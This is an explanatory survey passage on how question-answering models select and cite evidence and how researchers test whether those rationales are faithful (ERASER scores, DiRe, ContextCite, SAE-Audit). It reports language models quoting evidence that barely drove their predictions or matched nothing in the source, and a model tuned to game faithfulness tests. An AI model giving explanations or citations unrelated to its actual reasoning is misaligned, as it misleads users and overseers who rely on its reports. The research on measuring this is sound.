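| "Cannot answer" when nothing was missing | 13.3% | 25.3% |

The pipeline's selections matched the annotators' less closely than the joint reader's did, mostly because the pipeline selected extra sentences. Ranking the two by overlap with human evidence would therefore favor the joint reader, even though its selection plays no part in its answers. The joint reader also answered in one in five cases where a required sentence was missing. The pipeline did so less often, but it was also more likely to decline to answer when it had every sentence it needed.

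### Writing the answer first and the evidence second

A language model can write the answer and the evidence as one piece of text. Earlier models of this kind copied out the evidence word by word and sometimes made up sentences that were not in the passage. Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues (2020), in *FiD-Ex*, replaced the copied sentences with numbered markers:

1. The system puts a numbered marker in front of every sentence.
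2. It splits a long passage into chunks, adds the question to each, and encodes them separately.
3. A decoder, which can draw on all the chunks, writes the answer and then the markers of the supporting sentences, for example "False" followed by the markers for sentences 2 and 3.
4. The system looks up those sentences and displays them.

The decoder writes from left to right, so it has already written the answer when it writes the first marker. The choice of markers therefore can't have caused the answer, although the marked sentences may have, since the decoder could read them from the start. Lakhotia and colleagues accordingly describe the output as post-hoc evidence that helps people verify a prediction.

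They tested the markers on five datasets. Overlap in the table is an F1 score for the words shared with human-marked evidence. Both versions read only the first chunk of the passage.

| Dataset | Accuracy without markers | Accuracy with markers | Overlap without markers | Overlap with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 65.4% | 72.9% | 46.9 | 50.3 |
| Movies | 89.5% | 89.0% | 30.0 | 57.7 |
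| Evidence Inference | 64.2% | 63.3% | 14.8 | 29.4 |
| MultiRC | 78.3% | 78.7% | 67.2 | 72.3 |
| FEVER | 92.8% | 92.7% | 71.0 | 83.3 |

On Movies and Evidence Inference, overlap nearly doubled while accuracy fell slightly. This is what one would expect if the model had mainly improved at the separate task of picking out evidence sentences. The separation was clearer when Lakhotia and colleagues trained on only a quarter of the film reviews. The model learned what kind of sentence people mark in a review but not how to tell a positive review from a negative one. Overlap was still 50.8, but accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing between two labels.

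Accuracy and overlap can also rise together without one depending on the other. When the model read ten chunks of each medical article in Evidence Inference instead of one, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 74.1% and overlap rose from 29.4 to 49.8. The extra text could have improved the answers and the evidence selection separately.

Overlap with the annotators' choices is an imperfect measure even of whether the selected sentences support the answer. Lakhotia and colleagues examined 50 BoolQ outputs that didn't fully match those choices. In 36% of them, the selected sentences partly overlapped with the marked ones and were adequate on their own. Another 30% contained all the marked sentences plus others, and 8% were adequate with no overlap at all, because the annotators had marked only one of several possible sets. The selected sentences therefore supported the answer in about three quarters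 of the apparent errors. In 4% of the outputs, the model output a sentence number that didn't exist.

### Splitting the evidence in two

Trivedi and colleagues developed a test for readers that find the right answer without connecting the facts. They call this disconnected reasoning, or DiRe. For a question that needs two facts, the test has four steps:

1. Remove the first fact from the text, leave everything else in place, and run the reader.
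2. Put the first fact back, remove the second, and run the reader again.
3. Combine the two outputs without any reasoning. For the answer, take whichever one the reader gave with more confidence. For the evidence, take every sentence that it selected in either run.
4. Score the combination in the same way as an ordinary output.

The table applies this to the question about the Cold War, with invented confidence values. The text also contains a sentence about a war in Korea.

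| Sentence removed | Answer | Confidence | Evidence selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the Cold War | India | 0.8 | India's independence |
| India's independence | Korea | 0.3 | Start of the Cold War |
| Combined | India | | Both sentences |

The combination gets the maximum score for both the answer and the evidence, although the reader never received the two facts together. A reader that depended on the connection between them should have had trouble in the first run, because the text did not give the year to look for.

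A question that needs *n* facts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 splits, so three facts can be split in three ways and four in seven. The test uses the split on which the reader does best, because success on any split shows that it didn't need the whole chain. For each question, Trivedi and colleagues take the lower of the combined score and the reader's ordinary score. The average of these lower scores is the part of the reader's performance that disconnected reasoning could explain, and they attribute the rest to connecting the facts.

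XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after subtracting the part attributed to disconnected reasoning. A much simpler network with an F1 of about 60 had roughly the same remainder, so most of the apparent progress between the two models came from answers that didn't require both facts. A version of XLNet trained as a check on the method read one paragraph at a time, so it couldn't connect facts from different paragraphs. It still reached an F1 of 67.4, and the test correctly attributed nearly all of this to disconnected reasoning.

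Finding the evidence this way was even easier. When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet directly on the split texts, the combined outputs scored 59.8 for answers, 75.7 for supporting sentences and 91.2 for supporting paragraphs. So a reader can identify both correct paragraphs and give the right answer without using one paragraph to find the other.

However, the test can overstate the problem. A reader might connect the facts whenever it has both and guess only when one is missing. India, for example, is a good guess if the text mentions no other country's independence. The 54.4 points that Trivedi and colleagues subtracted from XLNet's score are therefore better read as what XLNet could achieve without connecting the facts than as proof of how it answered from the full text. Unfamiliarity with the shortened texts seems less of a worry, since a little training on them barely changed the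 results.

Their remedy is to make the reader judge whether the text is sufficient. Each question appears in three versions of equal length, one with both facts and two with one fact missing, and the reader gets no credit unless it classifies all three correctly. This lowered the answer score XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7. The "insufficient" label would be wrong if another paragraph contained the missing fact, but people who checked 115 questions found only two such cases.

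### Subtracting the shortcuts

Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, try to remove disconnected reasoning during training. They distinguish three routes to the answer, one through a single paragraph *s*, one through the remaining paragraphs *c*, and one through both together. Only the last is the reasoning they want. The network, *F*, runs three times on each example:

- *F*(*q*, *s*, *c\**): paragraphs from other questions replace the remaining paragraphs
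- *F*(*q*, *s\**, *c*): random changes to some of the words damage the single paragraph
- *F*(*q*, *s*, *c*): everything is intact

Here *q* is the question, and each run produces scores for the possible outputs. Training adds the three sets of scores, subtracts a learned constant, and adjusts the network so that the total favors the correct output. The trained reader uses only the third run's scores minus the constant. The first two runs are meant to account for whatever a single paragraph reveals by itself, so that the third has to learn what the paragraphs show together. But the same network does all three runs, so the shortcuts it learns in the first two may carry over into the third.

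Guo and colleagues applied this to four readers. DFGN and HGN add a network that links related parts of the text. Each cell gives the F1 score before and after the change. A lower DiRe score is better.

| Reader | Answers | Answers: DiRe | Sentences | Sentences: DiRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 47.5 → 45.5 | 83.8 → 82.8 | 64.1 → 54.6 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 | 86.6 → 86.6 | 64.8 → 63.6 |
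| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 | 83.8 → 85.4 | 64.0 → 61.6 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 | 81.4 → 83.5 | 59.0 → 58.1 |

The method changed BERT's evidence selection far more than its answers, which is again possible because the two outputs are separate. XLNet hardly changed, and DFGN's answers became more disconnected. HGN's answers improved the most, but its ordinary F1 fell by 2.4 points.

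The results look better under exact match, which gives no credit for partly correct evidence. The share of questions for which BERT's combined outputs named exactly the right two paragraphs fell from 17.3% to 3.7%, while F1 fell only from 73.9 to 67.5. Partial credit may explain the difference. If each run returns one right paragraph and one wrong one, the combination has two right out of four, which gives an F1 of 67 without ever being an exact match. For answers, exact match fell only from 35.3% to 33.7%, so the remedy left most of that problem in place.

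### Whether newer models still do this

DiRe is harder to interpret for large language models because they have memorized so many facts. A model that has stored the date the Cold War began can connect it to the sentence about India even if the other sentence is missing. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalizes such a model.

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives an example of disconnected reasoning in a language model. The model was asked which county Mark Dismore's birthplace is in, and was shown a paragraph stating that the city of Greenfield is in Hancock County. It correctly answered "Hancock County", but when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. It had apparently matched the word "county" without identifying Greenfield as the right city.

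To make such shortcuts less useful, Yun and colleagues rewrote the evidence for multi-hop questions with invented facts, then added false trails that lead to other answers of the same type. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, got 59.1% of the original questions exactly right when it received only the relevant paragraphs. This fell to 50.9% with the invented facts and 47.7% when the false trails were added, though another table gives 44.3% for that last condition. The first drop may reflect less help from memory, or flaws in the paragraphs, which a language model had rewritten. The second drop is fairly small, whereas a model that only looked for an answer of the right type should have done much worse once the text contained several. Yun and colleagues didn't run DiRe, so these figures can't be compared with XLNet's.

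Results in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) also suggest that language models often need all the facts. Across five models, accuracy fell to the level expected for the required fact in the least noticeable position among 18 documents. A reader that needed only one of the facts would be less sensitive to the position of the other. Models that reason at length before answering did as well with many distracting documents as with the relevant ones alone.

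*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, concludes that language models often skip intermediate steps, for example by directly associating the first and last names in a chain. Much of this evidence concerns facts that models recall from training, so it doesn't show how they use passages. Scores for the final answer don't show whether a model followed each step, so *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-step questions with a correct answer for every step, which lets researchers see where the reasoning fails. *FactCG* (2025) adapts the idea behind DiRe to fact-checking models and measures what share of their correct verdicts comes from connecting several sentences.

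### Evidence chosen to persuade

A program separate from the reader can search for text that would make the reader give a particular answer. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) call such programs evidence agents in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*. They first train a "judge" model to answer multiple-choice questions from full passages. An agent for each possible answer then looks for the sentence that, shown without the rest of the passage, makes the judge most confident in that answer. To select several sentences, the agent adds them one at a time.

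One type of agent tests every sentence on the judge. Another learns to predict the judge's output, which makes it less likely to select sentences that exploit a quirk in the judge but mean nothing to people. Neither type needs access to the right answer.

Perez and colleagues tested the agents on two sets of English exams for Chinese students, RACE and DREAM. In one experiment, people answered RACE questions after seeing a single sentence. The table shows the share of people who picked the answer that the sentence was meant to support.

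| Sentence shown | When that answer was right | When that answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Chosen by a person | 75.1% | 30.4% |
| Chosen by the best agent | 74.6% | 31.1% |

The agent was about as persuasive as a person, and a well-chosen sentence nearly doubled the share of people who picked a wrong answer. The judge was just as easy to persuade in one DREAM example, a conversation about how life might change over the next 50 years. The question was what the speakers were discussing, and the options were computers in the future, people's imagination, and possible changes in the future. For each option, the agents found a sentence that made the judge more than 99% confident in that option.

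Evidence that persuades a reader may not be the evidence it used. The judge gives only one answer to the full passage, yet three different sentences would each have led it to a different answer if shown alone. An agent learns how the judge would respond to one sentence, but not how it handled the whole passage. The agents' sentences also persuaded judges of other designs, which chose the supported answer more than 46% of the time with the best agents, compared with 25% by chance. This makes the sentences more useful as support but less informative about any particular judge, since models that work quite differently respond to them in the same way.

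The relationship changes if the judge reads only the agents' sentences. The agents then select the evidence before the judge answers, and text outside their selection can't affect the judge directly. Perez and colleagues pooled sentences from competing agents and had a judge answer from the pool. The judge, trained on short passages, answered 44.1% of questions about long passages correctly when it read the full passages. Its accuracy rose to as much as 50.2% with the pooled sentences, compared with 44.7% with random sentences.

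People also did well with pooled sentences, answering 73.2% of the RACE questions correctly after reading 3.3 sentences on average, compared with 82.3% after reading full passages of about 18 sentences. However, they still answered 69.7% correctly with sentences that only resembled the question, so removing irrelevant text accounted for much of the benefit.

### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose to make the later choice of evidence explicit and to check it. Their predict-select-verify procedure has three steps:

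1. The predictor answers from the full text: *ŷ* = predictor(*x*).
2. A selector chooses words or sentences, marked by a mask *h*.
3. The system runs the same predictor on the selected text and accepts the selection only if predictor(*h* ⊙ *x*) = *ŷ*.

This guarantees that the selected text is enough for the predictor to give the same answer. It also avoids the accuracy loss that usually comes with selection, because the displayed answer comes from the full text. A dominant selector can't influence the answer, because the answer is produced before the selector runs.

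The procedure doesn't guarantee that the selected text caused the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge this and don't claim that the selection includes everything the predictor used. In the bridge example, the predictor might read all four passages and take the year from B. If the selector then proposes A, the check succeeds because the predictor also answers 1931 from A alone. The check correctly verifies that A is sufficient, but editing A would not have changed the original answer.

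The check can be weaker still for a large language model that remembers the date, because even the irrelevant passage D could pass. Running the model on the question alone would reveal this problem. Even when the model doesn't remember the date, many selections can pass, including the entire text, so the selector needs another way to choose among them. Jacovi and Goldberg look for words that explain why the model chose one label over a specific alternative, because people usually want such explanations.

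The argument for predict-select-verify is that it matches how people will interpret the highlighted text. They may take the text as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it, or as evidence for a decision already made. Select-then-predict appears to provide a summary, but a selector trained on the task may determine the answer before it selects any text, without showing this. Predict-select-verify provides only evidence for a decision already made, and it checks that this evidence is sufficient. That is enough for checking a fact but not for disputing a decision.

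### Which should come first

Zheng and colleagues want the selector to be an "unbiased evidence collector", so they object to choosing evidence after the answer. Once the decision is made, a selector can look only for text that agrees with it. Predict-select-verify would even accept the sentiment words from their hidden-classifier example, as long as the predictor made the same prediction from them.

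They also object to the masked text that Jacovi and Goldberg use to build their explanations. A predictor trained on ordinary sentences may respond arbitrarily to a sentence full of gaps, so its answer would reveal little about how it reads normal text. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipated this by using BERT, which was pretrained to fill in missing words, and by also training it on inputs with random selections. EVAL-X relies on similar training, but very short selections may be unlike the training inputs of either model. Whole passages should be less of a problem than scattered words, because a passage is still ordinary text.

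The objection about order is harder to answer, but selecting evidence before answering doesn't by itself make the selection unbiased. Existing selectors fell far short of that in Zheng and colleagues' own experiments, which replaced single words in film-review sentences without changing the meaning. When the predicted sentiment stayed the same, the selection still changed in 34% of cases with Bastings and colleagues' method and in 23% with Lei and colleagues'. With Bastings and colleagues' method, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and reworded sentences, and got 45 out of 80 right, close to guessing.

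Perez and colleagues' competing agents come closer to what Zheng and colleagues want, because an agent selects evidence for each possible answer and the judge decides only after seeing the evidence for all of them. But this requires a list of possible answers, which multiple-choice exams provide. For a question such as when a bridge opened, a system would first have to propose some years, and it would probably use a reader that has seen the whole text to do so.

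## Testing by removing or isolating passages

An experimenter can rerun a system with some of the text removed, whether it selects its evidence before or after answering. If a passage helped produce the answer, removing it should make the model less confident in that answer. The model should stay confident when given only that passage if the passage was enough for the answer. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) turned these two expectations into scores that researchers still use.

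### The two ERASER scores

Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a model gives to its original answer when it reads the whole text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. The scores are

- comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)
- sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means that the model's confidence fell when the rationale was removed. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the model stayed confident with only the rationale. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident without the rationale, and a negative sufficiency score means the rest of the text was lowering its confidence.

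Some methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove or isolate the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results.

ERASER is also a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length |
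|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question | 3,583 |
| Movies | Whether a review is positive | 774 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer is true | 303 |
| CoS-E | Which answer to a commonsense question is right | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

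The human annotations are for measuring how well the model's selected passages match those people chose. Neither formula uses them, so anyone who can run the model can compute both scores on unannotated text.

### The bridge with passages missing

Suppose the reader in the bridge example has these confidences in "1931". The numbers are invented.

| Passages supplied | Confidence in "1931" |
|---|---|
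| A, B, C and D | 0.92 |
| B, C and D | 0.88 |
| C and D | 0.60 |
| A | 0.90 |
| none | 0.55 |

If the rationale is A, comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04 and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. The model does almost as well with A alone as with the full input, but removing A makes almost no difference because B gives the same date. If the rationale is A and B together, comprehensiveness rises to 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32. Measuring sufficiency for the pair takes one more run, with only A and B. If that run gives 0.91, sufficiency is 0.01.

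The model may have taken the date from A and used B only when A was missing, so we can't conclude from the 0.04 that A contributed little to the original answer.

What the model has memorized can also hide the passages' influence. This model is 55% confident in 1931 with no passages, so removing every passage lowers its confidence by only 0.37, even if it relied entirely on the passages when it had them. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) describes a proposal to adjust both scores for what the model predicts from an empty input. One simple adjustment is to divide both scores by 0.37. Removing A and B then accounts for 86% of the possible drop, and supplying A alone restores 95% of it.

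This adjustment stops working when the model has memorized the date well. If its confidence with no passages were 0.90, the possible drop would be 0.02, and the irrelevant passage D might get the same sufficiency score as A. Deleting passages could then no longer show whether the model got the date from them or from its training, though changing the date in the passages still might.

### Comparing with random deletions

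Removing any text can lower a model's confidence, so a drop means little without a comparison. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) traces the usual comparison to work from 2017, which held that removing important text should do more damage than removing random text.

DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention weights, by gradients, at random and with LIME, a method that removes random words many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. These are the averaged scores on two of the datasets:

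| Ranking | Movies: comprehensiveness | Movies: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On FEVER, a sufficiency score of 0.122 (lower is better) is no improvement over random words, which get the same score. On Movies, attention does improve on random words, scoring 0.097 against their 0.330. LIME scores best throughout, but it chooses words by measuring how the prediction changes when words are removed, which is also what the scores measure.

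On Evidence Inference, the attention ranking matched what people had marked much better than a random ranking did, scoring 0.506 against 0.014 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But removing the words selected by either ranking did not lower the model's confidence on average, with comprehensiveness at −0.002 for the attention ranking and −0.001 for the random one. The model was not very accurate on this dataset, with an F1 of 0.429, so the result may not carry over to better models.

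### Holding the selection fixed or running the selector again

DeYoung and colleagues didn't compute these scores for select-then-predict systems, which they considered "inherently faithful" as long as the selector and predictor are independent. With the selection held fixed, sufficiency is zero by design, because the predictor receives only the rationale.

A deletion test on such a system can hold the selection fixed and rerun only the predictor, or rerun the selector as well. In the earlier question about the railway bridge, the selector uses the passage about the railway to choose the new bridge (1968) over the old one (1931), but passes only the passage with 1968 to the predictor.

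| Passage removed | Selection held fixed | Selector runs again |
|---|---|---|
| Which bridge the railway uses | Still 1968 | The selector may choose the old bridge, giving 1931 |
| New bridge, 1968 | The predictor has no passage and must guess or remember | The selector may choose the old bridge, giving 1931 |

In the top row, nothing can change because the selection is fixed. An experimenter who ran only this test would report that the railway passage had no influence, even though it determined the answer. Only rerunning the selector can reveal the influence of unselected passages.

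The fixed test is still useful for the narrower question of how much the predictor relied on what it received. Glockner and colleagues' system, for example, displayed a sentence from the article but probably relied heavily on the wording of the claim. Blanking the displayed sentence and running only the predictor would measure how much the prediction depended on that sentence.

When the selector runs again after an edit, the experimenter needs to record both the new selection and the new answer, because either can change without the other. Zheng and colleagues' rewording experiments reran the selector but counted only cases in which the predicted sentiment stayed the same, so their results concern influence on the selection, not on the answer. With Bastings and colleagues' method, replacing a word often changed whether words five or more positions away were selected. These changes occurred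 in most of the sentences rather than in a few unstable ones, which makes the selector's behavior harder to predict.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, cite earlier experiments in which networks made highly confident predictions for images that resembled random noise. Confidence may therefore fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing words mattered. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for test inputs that resemble the training data, whereas earlier evaluations usually deleted words or replaced them with a fixed value.

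Choosing a suitable replacement for the removed text can reduce the problem. Brinner and Zarrieß fill the gaps with padding, the blank tokens used to bring short texts up to a standard length, because the model learned in training that they carry no information.

Because the altered inputs are unusual, a model can also score very well even if its rationales have nothing to do with its answers. Full texts, isolated rationales and leftovers look different from one another, so a model can answer normally on full texts, stay confident on isolated rationales and become unsure on leftovers. Hsia and colleagues greatly raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing any prediction or explanation on ordinary test inputs. This takes deliberate effort, but a high score is weak evidence that a model's answers depend on its rationales if someone tuned the model for the test.

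A 2019 method called ROAR trains a new predictor on texts with passages removed, so that such texts are familiar to it. But if the selector's choice of passages signals the answer, the new predictor can learn to read that signal, which makes a meaningless selection look sufficient. Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to avoid this problem.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* adds that a test on a retrained model no longer measures the model people are using. Retraining also makes redundant evidence look unimportant. If passages A and B both give the date a question asks for, and someone removes A from every training example, the new predictor learns to use B and loses almost no accuracy. The small loss doesn't show whether A was a poor rationale or a good one with a duplicate.

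### One passage at a time

Leave-one-out testing removes each passage in turn and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It needs one extra run per passage. *MaxShapley* (2025) notes that the method gives too little credit to redundant sources, since removing either of two equivalent passages may barely change the result.

Removing facts one at a time overstates their combined effect when an answer needs two facts together. Suppose a model is 90% confident when it has both facts and 20% confident with one or neither. Removing either fact lowers confidence by 70 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 140 points, but removing both facts also lowers it by only 70. Adding just one fact when the model has neither leaves confidence at 20%, so testing each fact by itself would show no effect for either.

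The Shapley value, from game theory, handles both cases by averaging a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. In the two-fact example, each fact gets 0.35. For the bridge, suppose that C and D stay in place and that removing only B also gives 0.88. Adding A before B raises confidence from 0.60 to 0.88, and adding it after B raises confidence from 0.88 to 0.92. The average of these gains, 0.28 and 0.04, is 0.16. B gets the same value, and the two add up to the full drop of 0.32.

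The exact calculation requires a separate run of the model for every subset of passages, which means 16 runs for four passages and 1,024 for ten. Approximate methods sample only some of the subsets, but according to *MaxShapley* each sample still takes a lot of compute to evaluate. Dividing the credit equally also doesn't reveal which passage the model used in the original run. A and B would get 0.16 each even if the model had taken the date from A and would have used B only if A were missing.

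### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate the influence of many pieces of text from a small number of runs:

1. Save the model's original response and split the supplied text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep or drop each source at random, as if by tossing a coin, and compute how likely the model is to write the saved response from what remains. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
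3. Fit a linear model, log-odds of the response ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *vᵢ* is one if source *i* was kept and zero if not.
4. Use each weight *wᵢ* as that source's influence.

The method predicts log-odds because a linear model of probabilities could give values below zero or above one. It fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. It also reduces the number of runs needed, which grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

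The response stays fixed across deletions so that every run produces one comparable number, the model's score for that response. If the model wrote a new response after each deletion, the experimenter would have to judge whether "It opened in 1931" and "The bridge dates from 1931" are the same answer, and chance differences between runs would look like effects of the deletion. Scoring an existing response also takes less compute than writing a new one.

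Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, use the same principle in a leave-one-out test. Their score for a document *d* is

[log *p*(response | all documents) − log *p*(response | all documents except *d*)] / length of the response

In one study, models wrote longer and more hedged responses when they received more documents, which shrank the effect per word. When the responses could vary in this way, the test flagged up to 37% of the filler documents as influential. With a fixed text, the rate was much lower and stable. Some of the 37% may not be errors, because filler can influence a response that the model writes freely.

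The score of a fixed response also depends on its wording. If the model copied the phrase "opened to traffic" from A but took the year from B, deleting A would make the whole sentence less likely. Scoring only "1931" avoids most of this problem. The score also doesn't show what the model would answer without the deleted passages. In the bridge example, confidence in 1931 falls to 0.60 without A and B, but 1931 remains the answer.

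Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. They removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how far the probability of the response fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity. Attention came close with Llama but did poorly with Phi.

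This test uses deletions to judge a method built on deletions, so it shows that the scores predict what deletion does, but not that deletion reveals how the model used the full text. A better check uses texts with a planted instruction that overrode the answer, because the cause is then known. ContextCite ranked the planted instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. However, this is an easy case because there is one strong cause and no duplicate of it in the text.

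Redundant passages cause problems for any linear model. In the bridge example, the best fit without LASSO's penalty gives A and B a weight of about 1.02 each. It predicts confidences of 0.94 with both passages, 0.85 with one and 0.67 with neither, when the true values are 0.92, 0.88 and 0.60. These errors are modest, but they grow with the number of duplicates. If ten passages all give the date, a random deletion removes all of them once in 1,024 tries on average, so 32 runs would probably never include the case in which the date is missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest leaving a few deletions out of the fit to check whether the linear model predicts their results.

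They describe several other failures:

- A response may read "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in place during the test, so the source for the birth year may get no credit for the age.
- Deleting a sentence can change what the next one means. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing Charlie's sentence makes "he" refer to John.
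- A passage that supports the answer gets a low score if the model already knew the fact. This is correct for a measure of influence, though it may surprise people who expect a citation.

The 32 runs also mean that an explanation takes 32 times as much compute as the response itself, although the same runs can be used to explain every statement in the response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces this compute by training a model once, on deletions from many examples, to use attention weights to predict the effect of a deletion. A new example then doesn't need its own large set of deletions.

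Leave-one-out may work better than its known weakness suggests. Liu, Wang and colleagues built sets of documents in which two gave different correct answers and the rest were filler. In a test with redundant filler, the documents that leave-one-out ranked highest covered 79.2% of the answers, 14.4 percentage points more than a random ranking. ContextCite beat the random ranking by 10.5 points, and BM25, a standard search score based on shared words, did no better than random. But the test measures how well a method finds documents that contain the answers, which may not be the ones the model used.

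### Removing the evidence that language models cite

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) used deletion to test the explanations of current language models. The models read the registered plan of a clinical trial, predicted whether the trial would finish or stop early, and quoted up to five pieces of evidence from the plan. Shen matched each quotation to a line or sentence, deleted those passages, and ran the models again on the shortened plan.

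As a baseline, Shen deleted the same number of randomly chosen passages, with a total length within 25% of that of the cited passages. The study covered 250 trials and compared two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, with a much simpler predictor called a probe. The probe adds up weights for clinical concepts that a small language model detects in the plan, and it cites one passage for each of its five most heavily weighted concepts. The table shows the average change in the predicted probability of stopping early.

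| Predictor | Cited passages deleted | Random passages deleted | Ratio | Prediction unchanged without cited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 | 0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 | 14% |

For 37% of the trials, deepseek-v4-flash gave the same probability after all the evidence it had cited was removed. The evidence may still have influenced some of these predictions. The model used only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of five percent, so rounding could hide small changes. A plan can also repeat the cited information elsewhere.

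The ratios are more informative but also need care. Deleting the cited passages changed deepseek-v4-flash's predictions more than the probe's, but deepseek-v4-flash has the lower ratio because random deletions also changed its predictions a great deal. Shen averages the size of each change regardless of its direction, so any chance variation between two runs adds to both columns and pulls the ratio towards 1. Running the model twice on the unedited plan would show how much of the 0.110 is chance. The comparison may also favor the probe because it reads only the first 512 tokens of a plan. Some of the random passages probably came after that point, where deleting them could hardly affect the probe's predictions.

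When deleting a passage changed a prediction, the change was in the expected direction about 74% of the time for the language models and 79% for the probe. For example, deleting evidence that a trial would stop early should lower the predicted chance of stopping. So the cited passages had some influence on the language models, though on this task not much more than other passages of similar length. Between 16% and 19% of the language models' quotations matched nothing in the plan, so they could not be tested by deletion.

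The difference disappeared on a second task, in which the same three predictors estimated how many people a trial would enroll. For all three, deleting the cited passages had 1.8 to 1.9 times the effect of deleting random ones. When Shen instead kept only the cited passages, the estimates changed less than when only random ones were kept, and this advantage was larger for the language models than for the probe. Deepseek-v4-flash's estimate moved by 0.345 on a logarithmic scale with only its cited passages and by 0.673 with only random ones, while the probe's moved by 0.247 and 0.360. How faithful a model's citations are therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

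### Searching for evidence that scores well

A system can search for a selection that scores well instead of scoring one that has already been made. Brinner and Zarrieß do this for text by gradually adjusting a mask until the model's confidence is high when given only the kept words and low when given only the rest.

Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026), in *Tree-of-Evidence*, search among larger pieces. Their main task is to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. The pieces are hourly sets of measurements and three-sentence chunks of radiology reports. The search starts with no evidence and adds one piece at a time. At each step it keeps the eight best sets found so far, which lets it find pieces that are useful only in combination. It ranks them by

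score = *C* + *S* − 0.05*K*

*C* is the model's confidence in its original prediction when it sees only this set, and *K* is the number of pieces. *S* is one minus the gap between the risk predicted from the set and the risk predicted from everything.

Suppose the model predicts a 0.80 risk of death from all the evidence. Leaving out the penalty for the pieces used, a set of evidence that gives a predicted risk of 0.70 scores 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60. A set that gives 0.80 scores 0.80 + 1 = 1.80, and one that gives 0.95 also scores 0.95 + 0.85 = 1.80. With these settings, *S* gives no extra reward to evidence that exaggerates the risk, but doesn't penalize it either.

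The system ranked patients by risk almost as well with five pieces as with everything. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, was 0.800 with five pieces and 0.806 with everything. Nnamdi and colleagues call this sufficiency, but AUROC measures how accurately the system ranks patients. ERASER's definition of sufficiency is closer to the average gap between the risks predicted from five pieces and from everything, which was 0.040.

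The two kinds of score disagreed when they left out *S*:

| Selection of five pieces | Average gap from the full prediction | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 0.040 | 0.111 |
| Search without *S* | 0.080 | 0.137 |
| Five highest-ranked pieces, no search | 0.081 | 0.136 |

Without *S*, the search favors the pieces that most strongly support the predicted outcome. Removing these pieces lowers the model's confidence more, so comprehensiveness improves, but the pieces alone reproduce the model's prediction less accurately. Someone comparing the methods only by comprehensiveness would therefore choose the ones that distort the prediction more.

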